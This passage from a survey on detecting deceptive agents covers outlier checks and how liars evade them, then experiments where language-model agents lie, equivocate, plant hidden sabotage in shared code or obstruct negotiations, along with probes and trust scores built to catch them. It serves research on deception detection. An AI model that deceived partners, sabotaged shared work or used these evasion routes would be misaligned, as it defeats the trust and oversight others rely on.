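An observer may be able to see whether an agent acts on its stated opinion, even though it cannot see what the agent believes. If D warns the buyer that the supplier will fail and then orders from the same supplier, its warning was probably insincere. If D cancels its own orders, it probably meant what it said, though a deceiver with enough at stake might cancel a small order to be convincing. The buyer can also ask D for its reasons. If D says that a factory flooded, the buyer can check this, and a true report should also explain D's other unexpected opinions.

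These checks take time, but they avoid treating the alarm as proof of deception. Johnson and Santos's model likewise separates detecting a suspicious message from analyzing whether it is deceptive. This separation also protects honest disagreement. If advisers know that every unexpected opinion will lower their standing, they have a reason to repeat what others expect, and the buyer gains little by asking several of them.

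### Deceivers that know the expected opinion

A deceiver can also avoid detection by staying close to the opinion others expect. In the example, D can report 0.52 without reaching the threshold of three standard deviations. If the buyer relies on D and requires a probability of at least 0.6 before it orders, this small lie stops the purchase. The check limits the size of the lie, which helps when only a large lie would be harmful.

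Li and Santos argue that such evasion is hard because a liar would have to consider both what the listener expects and what the listener thinks the liar intends. They call this higher-order deception and believe it is much more mentally demanding. *Dartmouth Engineers Develop New Way to Know Liars' Intent* (Bonette, 2019) describes their example from the film *Ocean's Eleven*, in which thieves tell the owner of a vault that they will take only half the money if he doesn't call the police. They expect him to call anyway, and when he does, they arrive disguised as police and take the rest.

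Mental effort may deter a human liar, but it does little to deter a program. If D can see the other advisers' opinions and past answers, it can calculate its own expected opinion with the same formula the buyer uses. If it can't see the current opinions, it may still be able to estimate them. In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues study deceivers that reason about what their target believes. The buyer could make evasion harder by collecting all the answers before revealing any.

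An accomplice can help an adviser tell a larger lie without being detected. Suppose adviser A also lies and answers 0.40 instead of 0.80. D's expected opinion drops from 0.815 to 0.635, so D's answer of 0.40 is only about 2.4 standard deviations away and passes. D's lie can protect A in the same way, because it lowers A's expected opinion.

Repeated small lies are easier to detect if the buyer combines evidence from several answers. An adviser that lowers every answer by 0.25 never reaches the threshold with a single answer, since each gap is typically about 2.5 standard deviations. But chance variation should largely cancel out over ten answers, and an average gap of 0.25 would be about eight standard deviations from zero.

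This works only if the buyer has a record from before the lies began. Suppose D has lowered every opinion by 0.25 from the start. Its average is then 0.35 instead of 0.60, and the formula predicts an answer of 0.565. D gives that answer when its real opinion is 0.815, so the gap is zero. The method detects changes in behaviour, so it misses a deceiver that has always lied in the same way.

Researchers who study deception in human messages face similar evasion. Belk College of Business' *Behavioral Control of Deceivers in Online Attacks* describes a project funded from 2015 to 2019. Because online attackers keep changing their behaviour to escape detection, the project looked for behaviours that deceivers have trouble controlling. The details the plaintiff neglected would be one candidate, because she could not have changed them without first noticing that they mattered. But a program with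 access to the claims an honest agent would make can check its story against all of them before sending it.

### The record a first lie needs

The check can catch an agent's first lie, but only if the agent has sent earlier messages. Li and Santos gave it 100 truthful answers from every agent before one of them, the plaintiff, lied. A newcomer has no past answers from which to compute its average or its correlations with other agents, so the formula can't predict its opinion. A deceitful agent can therefore evade this check too by returning under a new name.

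When the observer doesn't know the speaker, Li and Santos recommend comparing the speaker with honest people who reached the same conclusion. This method doesn't require the speaker's history, but it requires a group of people the observer already knows to be honest. In the simulation, it also gave a much weaker signal than the other method.

Li and Santos later used human data. According to Bonette, their 2019 study drew on a 2009 survey of 100 people's opinions on controversial topics and a 2011 collection of 800 real and 400 fictitious reviews of 20 hotels. Santos claimed that, as far as the researchers knew, no other method both detected deception and distinguished malicious acts from harmless ones. Bonette also reports that the method's main practical limit is the amount of data needed to measure how far speakers have departed from their own past arguments. A user who posts only one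 hotel review provides almost no such data.

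## Detecting deceivers among language-model agents

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write text. Agents built on language models can argue, make promises and offer excuses. A detector therefore has more to examine than a list of ratings, but a deceiver also has more ways to mislead others without saying anything they can check. Many experiments since 2025 have placed these agents in games where at least one player has a reason to deceive the rest.

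### Offers that are too good to be true

One way to judge a stranger's message is to work out what each side would gain from the deal it proposes. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players negotiate in private, two at a time, then all reveal their orders at once, so a player can promise support and attack instead. The labelled lies in this study came from people, but detecting them also meant analysing free conversation, as it does with language-model agents.

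The detector, CTRL-D, first translates a message into the moves it proposes. It then uses part of CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy at about human level, to estimate how well each player would do after different moves. From these estimates it calculates three quantities:

bait = *R*(accept, keep) − *R*(decline, keep)

switch = *R*(accept, keep) − *R*(accept, betray)

edge = *S*(accept, betray) − *S*(decline, betray)

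Here *R* is the value to the recipient and *S* the value to the sender. The first word in brackets is the recipient's choice and the second is the sender's.

Suppose a buyer would make a profit of 10 with its usual sensor supplier (the figures are illustrative). A new seller, who wants payment in advance, offers a price that would raise the profit to 25. If the seller keeps the money and sends nothing, the buyer loses 40 and the seller gains 60. The bait is the extra profit of 15 that the offer promises, the switch is the difference of 65 between the promised profit and the loss, and the edge is the seller's gain of 60. An honest seller making the same offer would produce the same numbers, because they measure the temptation to cheat, not the intention. CTRL-D feeds these numbers into a neural network together with a numerical summary of the message's wording.

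The test used 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, from games that Denis Peskov and colleagues had published in 2020. Players in those games recorded whether each message they sent was a lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues compared CTRL-D with the language model Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. They call this baseline "fine-tuned" at one point, but their method section describes a model that received instructions and no extra training. In "direct judgment", Llama judged whether a message was deceptive from its text, the board and the orders that CICERO predicted for the sender. In "alignment judgment", it flagged a message if at least half of the proposed orders differed from CICERO's predictions.

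| Detector | Precision (share of flagged messages that were lies) | Recall (share of lies flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with translations corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| Llama, direct judgment | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama, alignment judgment | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Earlier neural network by Peskov and colleagues | 0.263 | 0.171 |

When judging messages directly, Llama flagged 45.5% of them and did only slightly better than random flagging at the same rate, which would give a precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.455. CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, 19 of them lies. It missed the other 61 lies, and in 41 of those it had found no proposed moves to evaluate. Its one false alarm was a message from a player who could have gained by betraying a partner but kept the promise.

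Twenty flags are too few to measure precision accurately, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 75%. Wongkamjan and colleagues also tried the detectors on a larger collection of games between people and CICERO. Human reviewers compared senders' proposals with their later orders, much as the agents of Schillo's group compare announcements with moves. The reviewers confirmed 72.7% of CTRL-D's flags and 28.2% of alignment judgment's. Nobody had labelled the lies in this collection, so the detectors' recall there is unknown.

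CTRL-D keeps no record of senders, so a deceiver gains nothing by changing its name, but a player who has just lied five times faces no more suspicion than anyone else. The method also needs good estimates of what each move is worth to both sides, which are easier to get for a board game than for a market.

### Impostors among the crew

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models find deceivers while playing a text version of the game *Among Us*, whereas the detector in the Diplomacy study only watched. In the game, five crewmates carry out tasks while two impostors pretend to be crewmates and kill them. When a player reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the players talk for three rounds and vote on whom to eject. The models received the rules but no examples of how to deceive.

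A player is given its surroundings, its recent observations and what the others say, all from the current game. The program assigns roles at random, so a record of earlier games would not help identify the impostors.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025. They gave each model two Elo ratings, the type of rating used in chess: one for deception, from its results as an impostor, and one for detection, from its results as a crewmate. An impostor's expected chance of winning is

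1 ÷ (1 + 10^[(*C* − *I*) ÷ 400])

where *I* is its own rating and *C* is the average rating of the crewmates. After the game, its rating changes by 32 × (result − expected chance), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1,600 against a crew averaging 1,500 has an expected chance of 0.64, so it gains about 11.5 points by winning and loses 20.5 by losing.

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering had much higher deception ratings than the others, but their detection ratings were no better than those of smaller and older models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that progress in AI was improving deception more than detection.

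The detection rating is only a rough measure. Crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anybody, and impostors win if the game runs out of time. Each game also has five crewmates and only two impostors, so one good detector affects the outcome less than one good deceiver. Detection ratings would therefore be closer together than deception ratings even if models differed equally in both skills.

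Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games and studied what the players said. Each game had four to eight players, all using Llama 3.2. Crews that ejected more players won more often, which partly follows from the rules. The number of discussions and the length of the statements made almost no difference.

Impostors rarely made outright false claims. They mostly equivocated, giving vague or hedged answers whose meaning they could later deny. This seldom helped them win, but a trust model that records broken announcements would have little to record, because an impostor that says it was "around the lower corridor, probably" has announced nothing that its later conduct could contradict.

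### Detectors that look inside the model

A model's owner can examine its words and also its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results to get a score for deception. Their best training data came from models told to pretend to be dishonest. Probes trained on this data achieved an AUROC above 0.95 on statements from the game, which means that a randomly chosen deceptive statement scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one more than 95% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

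This is consistent with the poor detection ratings, because the players had only the conversation and the moves they had seen one another make. A trading partner is in the same position, since it can't normally read the activations of another company's agent.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many lies. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs in which an agent had falsified something when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns. Reducing false alarms to 1% cut the detection rate to 18.9%. Even at 2%, an honest agent would have about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm over 20 turns if the errors were independent.

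The researchers obtained these activations by feeding records of Gemini agents into a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. An observer could therefore use the method without access to the suspect's own activations, but it would need a detailed record of the suspect's steps, which a peer rarely has.

Probes trained on such games may also learn to recognise the impostor's role instead of the lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) separates the two with 6,464 statements from the *Among Us* sandbox, which include true and false statements by both impostors and crewmates. Crewmates lie so rarely that the researchers had to instruct models to assert a specific falsehood in 1,616 replayed situations. An impostor that truthfully reports its past location is deceptive by role but isn't lying, and a peer might care about either the role or the lie.

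### A hunt for saboteurs

The AI Village is a project in which language-model agents each have a computer, internet access and a persistent memory, and talk in a group chat. In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Tekofsky describes a 2026 experiment in which twelve of these agents developed a computer game together. At the start of each day, every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day. Saboteurs tried to slip a reference to an egg into the game. The others could inspect the code, call up to four meetings a day and vote to exclude a suspect until the next day.

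The agents caught Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1. They failed to catch Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each of which succeeded on its second try. Catching Haiku took little skill because it announced its plan in the group chat.

They also unanimously voted out GPT-5, which was never a saboteur. Technical problems had kept it quiet on the first day, which made the others suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to see the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces in one of GPT-5's scripts. Every other agent went along with the accusation, and GPT-5 apologised. The apology was no evidence of guilt, and the unanimous vote was much weaker evidence than it looked because the others were following DeepSeek's claim. Yu and Singh had tried to prevent this kind of error by allowing witnesses to report only their own dealings.

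Some agents made mistakes that others could take for sabotage. For example, DeepSeek invented a die roll, and Gemini 2.5 botched a code review. The other agents then had to judge whether the failure was deliberate, just as the buyer did when the sensors never arrived.

Six saboteurs are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. If each counted as one independent trial, catching four would be compatible with a true rate between about 22% and 96%. Tekofsky does not give the total number of accusations, so the rate of false accusations is unknown. The agents also had unequal chances to play saboteur, and Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 never rolled a 1. The agents' memories were of limited use in picking suspects, because the daily roll made yesterday's saboteur no more likely than anyone else to be one today.

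### Scores for keeping one's word

Trust scores should be more useful when the same agents meet repeatedly and their interests stay the same. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026), groups of five agents played ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move and then chose its real move. All five saw the announcements, moves and payoffs. Each agent then gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5, without using a set formula, and a short comment. The program added these scores and comments to the scoring agent's instructions for the next round.

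The models' honesty varied greatly from game to game. In groups where all five agents used the same model, GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% of its announcements in one game and 96.7% in another. The rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama-4-Maverick. A model's record of keeping promises in one game could therefore be a very poor predictor of whether it would keep them in another.

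The 96.7% came from the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a bill. Each gains by ordering an expensive dish, but all do better if everyone orders a cheap one. The GPT agents announced cheap dishes, ordered expensive ones and earned 2 points each per round. Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements in the same game, but they announced expensive dishes, ordered cheap ones and earned almost 3 points. The honesty ratio of Schillo's group would be close to zero for both, so an agent would need the separate cooperation score to tell which are better partners.

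The private plans also show whether an agent had intended to break its word. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT and Llama agents had planned over 96% of their broken announcements in advance. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice, GPT agents had planned only 4.5% of theirs and mostly changed their decision after announcing it. Peers see the same broken announcement in either case. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

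The trust scores tracked honesty rather than generosity. When Claude and GPT agents played the Diner's Dilemma together, both at first announced cheap dishes but ordered expensive ones. Within a few rounds they were truthfully announcing the expensive dishes, and average trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, although everyone still earned 2 points.

A lone Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. It kept cooperating when the others announced cheap dishes, even though its instructions included its own trust scores. Every group in the experiment used scores, so the results do not show whether the scores helped.

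### Identifying an adversary and acting on it

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, compared agents with and without trust scores. Five agents negotiated a project with five issues and four options for each, giving 1,024 possible deals. They took turns proposing a deal, and the others voted. A deal needed four of the five votes, counting the proposer's, so one agent could not block it. One of the five secretly wanted no deal and had to disguise its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. The same agents played 20 successive games over different projects without seeing transcripts of earlier games, so their trust scores were their only record of past conduct.

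In one version, the scores came from the beta reputation system of Jøsang and Ismail. After each game, the language model counted positive and negative observations of each counterpart in the public transcript. Meeting another party's concern could count as positive if that party confirmed it. Raising a new objection without explanation after others had met the old one counted as negative, but merely rejecting a deal did not. If *p* and *n* are the two counts for the latest game, the program updates its running totals *P* and *N*, which start at zero:

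*P* becomes 0.9 × *P* + *p* ÷ (*p* + *n*)

*N* becomes 0.9 × *N* + *n* ÷ (*p* + *n*)

trust value = (*P* + 1) ÷ (*P* + *N* + 2)

If a game yields no observations, the old totals shrink by a tenth. A counterpart with three positive observations and one negative in its first game gets a trust value of 1.75 ÷ 3, or 0.58. If the second game yields two negative observations and no positive ones, the totals become 0.675 and 1.225, and trust falls to 0.43. Dividing by *p* + *n* keeps long games with a lot of talk from counting more than short ones, but it also gives a single observation in one game as much weight as ten in another.

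Sarker and colleagues counted the adversary as detected when an honest agent trusted it less than every other counterpart. Random scores would produce this result a quarter of the time. In the main setting, the beta method detected the adversary in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments, depending on the model and instructions. When the model chose its own criteria, the detection rate was about 98% with Gemini-2.5-Flash but only 75% to 89% with Grok-4.1-Fast. With a fixed list of five behaviours, the rate was 74% to 77% with Gemini and over 95% with Grok.

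This measure is easier to satisfy than an accusation would be, because the adversary only has to rank last in trust. Under the beta method, average trust in the adversary ended at 0.42 to 0.51, close to the starting value of 0.5, while honest agents reached 0.75 to 0.80. Every game contained exactly one adversary. Somebody might still rank last in a group without one, so the experiment can't show how often agents would suspect someone in an entirely honest group.

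Detection did not reliably lead to better deals. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in agreement. Hard bargainers are honest agents that hold out for more than their minimum. The guidance for agents covered how to interpret trust scores and use them when proposing and voting.

| Honest agents received | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one hard bargainer |
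|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Beta scores | 53.0 | 45.0 | 45.5 | 35.5 |
| Beta scores and guidance | 50.5 | 46.0 | 50.5 | 68.5 |
| Random scores and guidance | 46.5 | 33.5 | 46.5 | 55.5 |
| Scores fixed at 0.5 and guidance | 41.5 | 31.0 | 36.5 | 49.0 |

Scores without guidance never raised agreement by a statistically significant amount. With guidance, beta scores raised it by 23 points for Grok with one hard bargainer. Random scores raised it by 10 points in the same setting, but that difference could have been due to chance. Sarker and colleagues also gave guided Grok agents the beta scores that unguided agents had formed. Agreement rose from 35.5% to 66%, so most of the improvement came from how the agents used the scores rather than from better scores.

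Every game had a deal that all the honest agents could accept and pass without the adversary. In many failed games, an honest agent proposed such a deal, but one hard bargainer joined the adversary in rejecting it. The hard bargainer had usually identified the adversary, but its private reasoning showed in only 0.8% of these cases that it recognised that the adversary's vote made its own vote decisive.

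The benefit of trust scores also depends on how often agents reach agreement without them. Reasoning versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini did so in over 94% of games, so the main comparison excluded these versions.

### When the name stays and the agent changes

In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) suggest using reputation models with language-model agents but warn that designers have to check the models' assumptions. One assumption is that agents' identities are stable. Sarker and colleagues kept every agent's name and role fixed for all 20 games, but with open membership, an agent could return under a new name and have its trust reset to 0.5. The adversary would gain little because its trust was already about 0.5, but honest newcomers would have trust scores much like an adversary's.

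With language-model agents, the reverse can also happen, when a provider replaces the model but keeps the agent's name. Suppose an agent has behaved perfectly for 20 games, giving it a beta trust value of 0.91, and the provider then switches to a model that behaves badly every time. Trust takes six games to fall below 0.5. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes discarding the old evidence and requiring a new check whenever the version changes. Trust would then return to 0.5 at once, but only if the provider discloses the change or somebody detects it.

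An agent's behavior may vary even when its model stays the same. The agents in *When Agents Lie* broke their word in some games and kept it in others, and *MiniRep* (2026) describes the reliability of language-model agents as highly dependent on the task. An agent could score another agent separately for each type of task, as Marsh's situational trust suggests, but each score would then rest on little evidence, as happened with the five intervals in TRAVOS.

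Agents could make up for short records by asking others. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), an agent decides after an encounter whether to gossip about its partner and with whom. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies public gossip among self-interested agents that choose whether to help one another. In conversation, a listener can ask a witness for details that a bare rating lacks, but a lying witness can invent them. The two experiments with trust scores avoided this problem because each agent judged only what it had observed.

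Agents also have to decide which claims to check. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) simulates customer service, using a trust value between 0 and 1 to control how readily a customer agent verifies what a service agent tells it. In one version of the rule for updating trust, a detected lie lowers the value by 0.30, while a claim that the customer accepts leaves it unchanged. A service agent that starts with high trust therefore faces fewer checks, and it keeps that trust as long as the customer accepts its lies. Checking a few claims at random, however trusted the speaker, would expose some of these lies.
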